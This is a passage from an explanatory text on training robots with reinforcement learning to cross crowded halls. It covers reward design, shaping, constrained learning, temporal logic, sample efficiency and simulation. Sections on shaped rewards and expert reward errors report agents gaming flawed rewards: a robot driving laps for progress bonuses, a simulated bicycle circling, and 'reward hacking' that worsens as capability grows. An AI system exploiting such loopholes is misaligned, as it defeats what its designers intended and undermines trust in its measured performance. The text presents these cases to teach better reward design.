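| 4 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 88 | 71 | 70 | 0.46 s |

Without the norm penalty, SA-CADRL usually passed on the right but also tended to overtake on the right, a mixture that pedestrians would find hard to predict. With the penalty, it followed one convention for all three kinds of encounter and took a few hundredths of a second longer.

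The convention was much weaker with four agents. The right-handed robot followed it in only about 70% of crossing and overtaking cases. The group attributes this kind of shortfall to a trade-off between politeness and time, because the polite route is sometimes longer. A larger norm penalty would make the robot more polite but slower. The designers therefore have to set another trade-off, this time deciding how long a detour the robot should take to avoid breaking a norm.

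These percentages also depend on the zones, because the test counted a breach whenever an agent spent more than half a second in one. The reward and the test therefore use the same definition of good manners. The results show that the robot learned what the designers wrote down, but not whether pedestrians would call it polite.

The only evidence for that is the ten unassisted runs in the university building. The robot used the right-handed policy, since people in North America keep right. According to Chen and colleagues, it generally passed on the right and overtook on the left, but they don't say how many exceptions there were or report any interviews with the people it met. In MIT's own account, *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct*, Chu (2017) adds that the robot drove for 20 minutes at a time and once got round a tour group.

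Some of the robot's polite behaviour came from its perception software rather than the reward, because the software added a comfort zone to each pedestrian's measured radius. In Chu's article, Michael Everett, one of the robot's designers, suggests that people walking together may need their own rule, such as not splitting them up. None of SA-CADRL's three zones covers this, so its reward has no specific penalty for driving between a parent and a child.

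### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward depends only on the result, for example 1 for reaching the far door and 0 otherwise. It comes closest to what the team wants, but it is hard to learn from. A robot that starts by moving at random may never cover the fifty metres, and hundreds of episodes can end with the same reward of 0. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but these can change which policy is best.

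If the team adds 0.01 to the reward for every metre of progress towards the door and deducts nothing for going back, the robot can repeatedly drive five metres forward and return, collecting 0.05 each time. Each lap takes 8.3 seconds, so in under three minutes the robot can complete 20 laps and earn as much as the reward for arriving, even though it is back where it started.

Randløv and Alstrøm had a very similar problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe this kind of circling as a common loophole.

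Deducting the same amount for going back closes the loophole. Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general condition in 1999. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and on every move from $s$ to $s'$ adds a bonus of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

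because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot can't change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

In the hall, the potential could be 0.01 for each metre covered towards the door. Without discounting, the robot gains 0.01 for each metre forward, loses 0.01 for each metre back, and loses any remaining bonus when the episode ends, so driving laps earns nothing. The bonuses and deductions cancel out over the whole crossing, but the bonuses come early, so the robot can learn which direction is useful long before it first reaches the door.

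The condition keeps the best policy the same, but training may end with a much worse one. A badly chosen potential can also slow learning. For example, if a large group stands between the robot and the door, the first steps of the detour lead away from the door and lose points. If the original reward penalises collisions too little, shaping does not correct that.

SA-CADRL's norm penalty doesn't meet the condition because it is meant to change which policy is best. This is reasonable if keeping right is part of the goal, as it probably is in a hall where everyone expects it. A penalty for leaving the middle of a corridor would be less reasonable, because driving down the middle is often a good way to avoid walls but is wrong when somebody is coming the other way.

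### How experts get rewards wrong

Professionals often confuse the goal with advice on how to reach it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and at least 13 rewarded habits such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. They examined eight of these rewards closely, and none of the eight papers separated the advice from the goal or guaranteed that the advice was harmless. The designers of one simulated racing car acknowledged that it didn't take the best line, partly because they had rewarded it for staying in the middle of the track.

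Knox and colleagues also propose checking a reward without any training, by scoring a few imagined trips by hand. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and in another it never leaves its parking space. Nobody would prefer the crash, but it scored higher under seven of the nine rewards they could check.

They then asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than parking until the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, on a rough estimate. One of the nine was the racing car's reward, which was designed for a video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

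The same check works on CADRL's reward. A completed crossing scores 1, standing still scores 0, and a collision halfway scores −0.25. (The check leaves out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as an aid to learning and not as part of the task.) If $q$ is the share of crossings that succeed, moving and standing still score the same when

$$q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times (-0.25) = 0$$

which gives $q = 0.2$. In five attempts, such a robot would complete one crossing of 50 metres and crash after 25 metres in the other four, so it would hit somebody every 37.5 metres. CADRL's designers never offered the reward as a safety standard, and the robots they trained did far better. Still, the sum takes a minute, and the team can do it before spending nine hours on training.

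One argument for small crash penalties is that a robot crashes constantly when it starts learning to drive. If the penalty is large, the robot learns to stay still, which is the right choice given how badly it drives. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. With the second option, the team has to tune the schedule of increases as well as the penalty.

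Experts also make mistakes with rewards for very small tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly research students, an hour to train a simulated creature on a grid of 16 or 36 squares. The creature had to spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

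For 53% of the participants, the final reward failed to describe the task correctly in at least one layout. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These values rank the conditions sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay by the water and keep drinking, because each step there usually earns 0.3, while a trip to the food risks several steps in a row at −1.

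Most participants (83%) ranked the conditions in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The team in the hall could easily overlook this too. If they gave the robot a reward of 0.01 at each decision for staying at least a metre from everyone, it would earn as much by standing in an empty corner for ten seconds as by reaching the far door.

A reward with this sort of mistake can still work in an easy test. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A reward that works in a quiet hall could likewise fail when a lecture ends and the hall gets crowded.

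In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way may come to fit one learning program. Of the 22 participants to whom the test applied, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. The group also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the creature did with each. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. These comparisons come from one toy problem, but they are a good reason not to copy CADRL's numbers into a different program and expect the robot to behave the same way.

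Trial and error also takes time. Participants tried about four rewards each, and trying four would take the team a day and a half at nine hours of training per reward.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the system is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a flawed reward. Better learning can make the problem worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes and its performance on the true goal drops sharply. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer with their final reward than with earlier versions. If so, a team could approve a reward after short runs and discover the loophole only in the long one.

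A related complaint is that a reward reduces everything the designer knows to one number. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, tested another approach on a simulated craft that had to fly through gaps in eight barriers in gusty wind. At each step, the program compared the craft's vertical speed with a recommended one and reinforced actions that brought the two closer. The craft succeeded in 90% of episodes after about 4,000 steps, against 10,000 for a standard method with an ordinary reward. When the standard method received the same comparison as a reward, it needed 20,000 steps and flew much closer to the edges of the gaps. Yang tested the idea only on three simple simulated tasks, and a person had to supply the recommended speed. For the hall, somebody would have to write down the right speed and direction for every encounter, and people can't put that knowledge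 into words.

### Limiting harm without pricing it

Chen and colleagues did not start out with a price for collisions. They first stated the problem as reaching the goal in the shortest expected time, on condition that no two bodies ever overlap, and turned the condition into a penalty to fit it into reinforcement learning. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the goal and the harm separate, though with a weaker condition. The robot receives a reward $r_t$ for doing the task and a separate cost $c_t$ for doing harm, and looks for the policy that solves

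$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

If each collision counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0, a limit of $d = 0.001$ allows an average of one collision per thousand crossings. The team now has to decide how many collisions are acceptable instead of how many seconds a collision is worth. This question is also uncomfortable, but the team can discuss it with the building's managers and insurers.

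A common way to solve the problem is to use a penalty again. The program maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raising $\lambda$ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it when the robot stays well below. So $\lambda$ has the same role as $C$ in the example of the gap, but the program searches for its value, so the team doesn't have to guess it.

The limit applies to the average over many crossings, not to each one. Suppose one crossing in a hundred is through a dense crowd, where the robot hits somebody one time in ten, and that it never hits anybody on the other crossings. The average is one collision per thousand crossings, which is within the limit, but the risk in the crowd is a hundred times higher than that. The best policy also tends to take as much risk as the limit allows, because a little more risk could save a few seconds somewhere. Separate limits for quiet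 and busy periods would protect the people in the crowd better.

Rare collisions are also hard to measure. A robot that averages one collision per thousand crossings has a 37% chance of completing a thousand without any, so the program may lower $\lambda$ just because the robot was lucky. The robot may also exceed the limit during training. A robot that stands still satisfies every limit, so if no way of crossing the hall is safe enough, the robot stays in the doorway.

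### Writing the task in temporal logic

Some requirements are about the order of events, such as staying out of a doorway until the people inside have come out. An ordinary reward depends only on the present step, so it can't express these requirements unless the robot keeps track of what has happened.

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this kind. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its basic operators, which are "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits. The hall task might read

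$$\square_{[0,90]}(d \ge 0.2) \;\wedge\; \lozenge_{[0,90]}(g \le 0.5)$$

where $d$ is the gap to the nearest person and $g$ the distance to the far door, both in metres. The square means "always", the diamond "eventually" and the wedge "and". In words, the robot must keep at least 0.2 metres from everybody for 90 seconds, and at some point in those 90 seconds it must come within half a metre of the door.

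A measure called robustness gives the margin by which a recorded crossing satisfies or violates the formula. "Always" takes the value at the worst moment, "eventually" takes the value at the best moment, and "and" takes the lower of the two values. If the robot gets within 0.1 metres of the door but once came within 0.05 metres of a person, the margins are 0.4 for the door and −0.15 for the distance, so the crossing scores −0.15. Arriving sooner can't make up for a near miss in this score, although it can with an ordinary reward.

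Li, Serlin and colleagues in Calin Belta's group at Boston University used this idea to train two robots to cook and serve hot dogs (*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, 2019). Their program turns the formula into an automaton, which is a chart of the stages of the task and the conditions for moving between them. At each stage, it rewards the robot for getting closer to meeting the condition for the next. A safety filter prevents conditions that would make the task impossible to complete, changing the robot's actions as little as possible.

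The robots trained in simulation, and their policies then ran on real arms. With the filter, neither robot broke a safety condition during training. When the group replaced the filter with a penalty, the robots learned to avoid the unsafe regions only gradually and entered them while learning. Two methods that imitated 200 demonstrations per robot failed to complete the cooking task in the group's tests.

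This method is easier to use at a kitchen bench than in a hall. In the kitchen, a motion-capture system tracked most of the objects, and the safety calculation assumed simple linear motion. The cooking formula produced an automaton with 22 stages and 43 transitions, and Li and colleagues warn that the size can grow rapidly as formulas become more complex. In the hall, if the robot had to track whether each of seven people was approaching, passing or already past, there would be $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. Sparse rewards also remained a problem with the formula. The robot was slow to learn to turn on the grill because that stage rewarded it only when the switch flipped.

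Somebody also has to write the formula correctly. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, say that this takes specialist knowledge and that complex specifications are often too difficult for non-experts. Their method learns the automaton from demonstrations and ensures that it never permits anything that breaks the stated safety rules. The robot then plans as if it were playing a turn-based game against its surroundings, and looks for a strategy that completes the task whatever the surroundings do. In the hall, a person could stand in the doorway, and then no strategy would succeed. To get a guarantee, the team would have to make assumptions about how people behave, and wrong assumptions about people made the hand-written planners freeze or drive too close.

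Manganaris and colleagues argue that formal specifications can express complicated tasks more briefly than rewards can, and are harder to exploit. This is convincing for requirements about order and timing, but less so for manners, because a formula can refer only to things that the robot measures. It is easy to write that the robot must keep 0.2 metres away, but to write "don't startle anyone", the team needs a way to measure when a person is startled and a threshold for it. If the threshold is badly chosen, a robot could satisfy it and still make people jump.

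## Why training takes so many trials

Once the team has written the reward or formula, the robot has to learn by trial and error how to score well on it. Ter and colleagues' figure of millions of interactions is typical. Several causes raise this number, and they have different remedies, so knowing how much each contributes helps in choosing among them.

### Finding a first success

Suppose the robot must make ten right choices in a row, each from five options, and receives a reward only if all ten are right. There are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible sequences, so a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in 9.8 million episodes. At 30 seconds an episode, that is a little over nine years of non-stop driving. Even if the robot never repeated a failed sequence, it would need about 4.9 million episodes for an even chance of success, according to the worst-case formula in *Bridging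 Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023).

Theorists call this kind of task a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version with two actions, where a wrong action ends the episode. With random exploration, the number of episodes needed to open a lock with $H$ steps grows as $2^H$, so each extra step doubles the number.

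The nine-year figure is a worst case. If each right choice earned its own reward, as with shaped rewards, the robot would find each one in about five tries and the whole sequence in about fifty. If two of the five options were acceptable at every step, random trying would succeed once in about 9,500 episodes, which takes just over three days. Having more than one acceptable option matters a lot in a hall, where most moments allow several reasonable moves.

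The robot can also explore more systematically, without any extra reward. If a wrong choice visibly ends the episode, the robot can return to the furthest point it has reached and try an option it hasn't tried there. It then makes at most four mistakes per choice and opens the lock within 41 episodes.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows the same contrast on a square grid. The learner starts in the top left corner and moves down one row and either left or right at each step. A chest in the bottom right corner may contain treasure, and the learner reaches it only by going right every time, with a small penalty per move. On a 50 by 50 grid, a learner that moves at random needs about $2^{50}$ episodes, or 1.1 quadrillion. (The paper prints "over a quintillion", which is about a thousand times too high.) A learner that assumes there is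 treasure until it has looked goes right whenever it knows which action does that. It works out at least one more move in each episode, so it needs at most 50 episodes.

Optimism of this kind is hard to use in a crowd. Osband and colleagues write that reasonably effective optimistic methods exist for problems small enough to list every state, but that practical ones for large problems remain a challenge. They propose randomly varying the value estimates instead. Optimism is also unsafe, because it favours actions the robot hasn't tried, and those include driving straight at a child.

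Distance is another problem in the hall. If the robot drives at full speed and picks a new random direction ten times a second, it moves 0.12 metres per decision, and most of these moves cancel out. After 420 decisions, enough for a whole crossing, it is typically only $0.12 \times \sqrt{420} \approx 2.5$ metres from the door where it started. It would take almost five hours to wander 50 metres away. Keeping to each random direction for a full second would cut this to about half an hour, but the robot could then drive towards a person for a full second before changing direction.

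Real tasks are often much easier than a lock. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan examined 155 tasks from video-game and grid-world benchmarks. For each task, they calculated how well every action would turn out if the player acted randomly from then on. In 104 of the tasks, always choosing the action that scored best was optimal. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, solved 77% of those within five million steps, but only 29% of the other 51.

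The hall probably has this property to some degree. A robot that turns towards a wall and then drives at random will hit something sooner than one that turns towards open floor, so even random driving shows which turn was better. In the combination lock, by contrast, a right first choice followed by random ones succeeds only about once in two million attempts. However, the 155 tasks were all deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always had the same result. Pedestrians can respond differently to the same action, and Laidlaw and colleagues left tasks involving chance to later work.

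### Working out which action mattered

Once some crossings succeed, the robot has to work out which of its actions made the difference, a problem called credit assignment. REINFORCE, the basic method that adjusts action probabilities directly, makes no attempt to separate them. After each episode it estimates how to change the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\hat{g} = G_0 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

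Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one of the chosen actions more likely. The program adds these up for all $T$ actions and multiplies the total by $G_0$, the return for the whole episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that reaches its goal after ten actions. All ten become more likely, including any that didn't help. The estimate is right on average over many episodes, but it can be badly wrong in any single one.

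Suppose a robot makes 300 decisions during a crossing and gets one reward at the end, but only one decision affects the result, such as whether to enter a closing gap. The sum then contains one useful term and 299 terms of noise. If the terms are independent and similar in size, the sum has 300 times the variance of a single term. Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$, so the robot needs about 300 times as many episodes as it would if the crossing involved only the decision that matters.

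*Agentic ESOpt* (2026), on training language-model agents, derives the same roughly linear growth under similar assumptions. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) gives an upper limit on the variance that grows with the square of the number of steps, but that limit also covers cases much worse than the typical one. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) provides some experimental support for linear growth. It used an artificial task based on handwritten digits, in which the experimenters could set how far ahead the learner had to look. The number of interactions needed was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to that distance, except when the distance was very short.

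A common refinement weights each action only by the rewards that came after it, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes REINFORCE in this form. The refinement changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every action.

Subtracting a baseline, usually the average return, reduces the noise in the weight updates. Suppose the robot already succeeds in 90% of crossings, and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without a baseline, every success scales the weight update by 1, even though success was likely. With a baseline of 0.9, successes scale it by 0.1 and failures by −0.9. The average squared scale falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so the noise variance is about ten times smaller and the robot needs about a tenth as many crossings.

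A value function, which estimates future reward from the robot's current situation, can help identify which action caused a failure. If the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.35 as the robot enters a gap, the program can attribute the failure to that move, even if the collision happens three seconds later. But the robot has to learn the value function from the same rare rewards, so early in training the estimates are poor and the program often identifies the wrong action.

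None of this works if the robot never succeeds. When every attempt scores 0, the REINFORCE estimate is also 0, so it has no noise but the robot learns nothing from it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested learners that were rewarded only if they got a whole sequence of symbols right. PPO and a related method, GRPO, made progress on the shorter sequences but did much worse as the length rose from seven symbols to ten. The paper attributes this to how little the learner can get from sparse outcomes, and says that gradient noise was not the bottleneck. A team that sees no improvement should first check whether the robot has ever succeeded, because a baseline won't help if it hasn't.

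Making fewer decisions helps with both problems. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one policy to set short-term aims and another to carry them out. If the upper policy chooses an aim once every $K$ steps, it makes $T/K$ choices per episode. With $K = 30$, it chooses ten aims in a 300-step crossing, such as which side of a group to pass. The lower policy gets its own reward for meeting each aim, so it receives feedback throughout the crossing. The method only works if the upper policy sets useful aims, because the lower policy will learn to carry out bad ones too.

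### Covering all the situations

A robot that has learned what to do about one person approaching from the left still has to learn about the right, and about two people at once. The best-known result on how the number of situations affects training comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. In the worst case, the number of samples needed is of order

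$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the result may fall short of the best possible return. A sample is one trial of one action in one state. The formula leaves out a constant and a logarithm that depends on $S$, $A$ and the accepted chance of failure. The reward at each step must lie between 0 and 1.

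Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task ends after each step. The robot then has to look ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

This number is cubed in the bound partly because small errors build up over a long wait. Suppose the robot loses one point for every decision it spends waiting for a gap to open. If the gap has a 1% chance of opening at each decision, the expected discounted loss is about 50 points. If the chance is 2%, the loss is about 34. Whether the robot should wait or go round may depend on which chance is correct, and it would need several hundred observations to tell them apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved their lower limit with tasks like this, in which some states are very likely to lead back to themselves.

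For a rough estimate of the bound in the hall, suppose the team describes one pedestrian by relative position and velocity, which takes four numbers, and the goal by its direction, which takes one. Rounding each number to one of ten values gives 100,000 states. With CADRL's 35 candidate velocities as the actions, there are 3.5 million state-action pairs. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the return can be as high as 100, so $\varepsilon = 1$ allows an error of 1% of that maximum. The formula then gives 3.5 trillion samples, which would take about 11,000 years to collect at ten decisions a second.

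Including the constant and the logarithm makes the number of samples far larger. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove a guarantee of the same order with an explicit constant, which gives about $10^{17}$ samples in this case for 95% confidence. A second pedestrian would add four numbers and multiply the total by roughly 10,000. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof that no method can do better, and supply their own proof for methods that decide in advance how often to try each action.

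CADRL's estimates settled after about 800 episodes, although it described each state with fourteen unrounded numbers. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the hardest task with a given number of states and actions. That includes tasks in which learning about one state doesn't help with any other, so the robot would have to learn separately about a pedestrian 2.0 metres away and one 2.1 metres away. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so practice with one pedestrian also improves the robot's behaviour with the other. The robot also never meets most of the possible combinations of those fourteen numbers, and rough estimates are often enough for it to pick a good action.

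But the bound is too optimistic for a real hall in one respect, because it assumes a simulator that can start from any state and try any action there. To practise meeting two people in a doorway, a real robot has to wait for that situation to occur.

### Practice that teaches little

The robot learns very little from most of that waiting. If one in ten episodes contains something to learn, roughly as in SA-CADRL's random practice cases, only about 300 of 3,000 episodes are useful. Rare encounters take even longer to learn from. If one crossing in a thousand involves somebody who stops suddenly to pick up a dropped bag, the robot needs 100,000 crossings to see it a hundred times, which would take 49 days of non-stop driving.

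The team can have the robot practise difficult cases more often, as Chen and colleagues did with collisions, but must then choose how often. If somebody stops suddenly in half of the training episodes, the robot may learn to stay well back from everyone, which suits those episodes but makes it slow in the real hall.

What a robot practises can matter even when the amount of practice stays the same. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several policies for 200,000 steps each on different sets of simple simulated floor plans, then tested them on a more complex plan with six pedestrians. A policy that practised in a corridor, a doorway and a crossing succeeded in 96% of test runs. One that practised without the doorway or the crossing succeeded in 78%. Most of its failures were collisions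 with walls and other fixed obstacles, and more training in a corridor might not have helped it much.

### What people already know

People also practise such behaviours a great deal, though they seem to learn them much faster. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months at free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. An infant active for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times each day, reaching a million steps in ten weeks.

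People don't learn to move about from a handful of trials. An adult who crosses an unfamiliar hall without trouble has been walking among other people for decades, and a fair comparison with the robot's training would count those years.

The comparison is hard to take much further. The study measured how much infants walk and fall, not how much of that practice they need. A child makes many small corrections within each step, so a step isn't a single decision in the sense used for robots. Infants also start with a body and nervous system that evolution has shaped for walking, and they are learning much else at the same time. They are small and light, so most of their falls do little harm, whereas a robot that fell into people 100 times a day would soon be removed from the hall.

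*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a new game. People took about two minutes to finish a simple game with ladders, enemies and a goal to reach. When the researchers changed how the game looked, so that new players could no longer recognise objects or guess what they were for, finishing took more than twenty minutes. A learning program that starts with random weights has no prior knowledge of this kind, so it starts every game in much the same position as the people who played the altered version.

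The experiment shows that prior knowledge can speed up learning about tenfold in one game. Nobody has a complete list of what the players knew, so engineers can't assume that giving a robot the same knowledge would make it learn ten times faster. The experiment also doesn't show what people could do with no prior knowledge, because even in the altered game the players knew that they were playing a game and that pressing keys would move something.

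In the hall, a robot that starts from random weights doesn't know that people are solid, that they usually keep going the same way, or that a couple holding hands won't let go to make room. These facts are so obvious that nobody would think to mention them, but the robot has to discover each one through its rewards, possibly by colliding with people. CADRL got some of this knowledge in advance from 500 starting trajectories generated by ORCA, and human demonstrations can supply more.

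### When identical runs disagree

The team may also have to train the same robot several times, because two runs with the same program, reward and settings can end differently. A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights and choose exploratory actions, and a number called the seed determines those random numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader could have mistaken them for the results of two different methods.

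In reinforcement learning, a small difference early in training can grow because the robot produces its own training data, whereas in supervised learning the examples stay the same whatever the network does. If a robot learning to pass people happens to hit somebody on its first few passes on the left, it will mostly pass on the right from then on and collect little further evidence about the left.

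Later work suggests part of the variation is avoidable. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2022), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied simulated robots that learned from camera images. Much of the variation came from a few runs that went wrong early, and one cause was numerical instability in the network. A simple change to one of the network's layers made the results considerably more consistent. However, they studied only one type of learning program, and the fix may not work for others.

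A few good runs are weak evidence that training is reliable. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues trained one of their policies with four seeds and got consistent learning curves. But if one run in five failed, all four runs would still succeed 41% of the time. The team would need 14 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure at that rate. If each run took nine hours, as SA-CADRL's did, 14 runs would take more than five days on one machine, and the team would have to repeat them after every change to the reward.

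### Two large projects

Two well-known projects from the late 2010s dealt with these difficulties mainly by collecting very large amounts of experience. In one, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) at Google used a method called QT-Opt to train robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. Seven arms made more than 580,000 real grasp attempts over four months. A policy trained on those recordings succeeded in 87% of grasps on unfamiliar objects. After the arms made another 28,000 attempts using the policy as it learned, it succeeded in 96%. The extra 5% of data probably helped so much because it contained the mistakes that this policy still made.

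Grasping from a bin suits trial and error because an attempt takes seconds, the robot can check for itself whether it is holding something, and dropping a toy hurts nobody. One robot would have to drive for 282 days without a break to make the same number of crossings, and its failures would involve people.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI (2019) trained a program on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand then solved moderately scrambled cubes about 60% of the time and the hardest scrambles 20% of the time, so even this much practice didn't produce a reliable robot. The task doesn't necessarily require 13,000 years of practice, since the project had a great deal of computing power and little reason to use less of it.

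In the OpenAI project, a conventional program worked out which face of the puzzle to turn next, and the network learned only how to move the fingers. If the network had also had to discover the solution by trial and error, its task would have been very close to guessing the code of a combination lock.

### Leaving the route to a planner

The same division of labour works for robots moving among pedestrians. In Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues' system, a conventional planner computes the shortest route on a map of the building at the start of each episode. The learned policy receives the next six points on this route, a metre apart, along with 128 distance readings from a laser scanner and the position of the goal. Training rewards the policy for progress along the route, but it can leave the route to get round people.

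Training a robot on 5-metre legs instead of a 50-metre route reduces each of the main causes of slow learning. The distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of time, so a robot moving at random takes a hundredth as long to get 5 metres from its start as to get 50. The shorter leg also takes a tenth as many decisions, so credit for the outcome has to be divided among fewer actions. The policy also doesn't have to learn the layout of the building, because a corridor on the way to the library looks much like a corridor on the way to the canteen.

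At one action every quarter of a second, 200,000 training steps amount to about 14 hours of driving, or 56 hours if each of the four parallel simulators ran 200,000 steps. It is unclear how much of the saving came from the planner. Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2021) write in a later summary of the project that learning without a planner needed more samples as the layout became more complex and often had a low success rate, but they give no figures. The published comparison is with the standard ROS planner, which uses the dynamic window approach.

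The table gives results for one simulated floor plan that the policy had not seen in training.

| Pedestrians | Learned policy with planner: success | Learned policy with planner: hit a pedestrian | Planner alone: success | Planner alone: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 90% | 7% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 10% | 74% | 23% |
| 16 | 80.5% | 19% | 62% | 35% |

The planner alone usually failed by freezing, and it hit a pedestrian in at most 2% of runs. The learned policy never ran out of time, but with 16 pedestrians it hit one in almost a fifth of runs. The learned policy has a clearly higher success rate, but the managers of a public hall might well prefer the robot that freezes. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues point out that a real robot could have a separate safety stop triggered by its sensors. That would prevent some collisions but also make the robot wait more.

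The simulated pedestrians followed ORCA and treated the robot as another pedestrian, so the policy was not trained on people who make no effort to avoid the robot.

The division also limits what the robot can do. The planner chooses the route once, before the robot sets off, so it can't respond if a tour group later fills the corridor. The learned policy could make the robot wait or squeeze past, but its training would do little to encourage turning round and taking another corridor, because it is rewarded for following the route. Replanning during the crossing would help, but somebody would have to write a rule for when to give up on a route. People in a crowd make this decision easily too, and would probably find it just as hard to explain.

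## Practising in simulation

Letting a planner choose the route reduces the number of trials a robot needs, and simulation makes each trial easier to run. A simulated robot can collide with people without hurting anyone, it needs no charging, and a computer can run thousands of copies of it at once.

### Thousands of robots at once

In parallel simulation, a single policy network controls all the simulated copies of the robot. At each step, the network takes in every copy's observation and computes all the actions together, and then the physics program moves every copy forward by a fraction of a second. The experience from all the copies is used to train the same network. Graphics processors run these steps quickly because they can carry out one calculation on many sets of numbers at once.

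Suppose 4,096 simulated robots practise for 15 minutes at real-time speed. Together they gain $4{,}096 \times 0.25 = 1{,}024$ robot-hours of experience, which would take one robot nearly 43 days without a break. At 42 seconds each, that is enough time for about 88,000 crossings of the hall.

But the extra copies don't shorten a crossing. In those 15 minutes each copy completes only about 21 crossings, so there are few chances to test the long-term effects of a change to the policy before training ends. Parallel simulation therefore helps most with behaviour that succeeds or fails within seconds, such as walking without falling over.

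Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two types of humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed and in a commanded direction. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots, and the group then ran policies from this training on the real robots. Training was fast partly because the group's programs kept their records and learned from them repeatedly, as CADRL did. PPO, the usual method for this work, discards its records after each round of updates. The reward had fewer than ten terms, while earlier ones often had more than twenty. Its penalties started small and grew as the robots stayed upright for longer, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for crash penalties.

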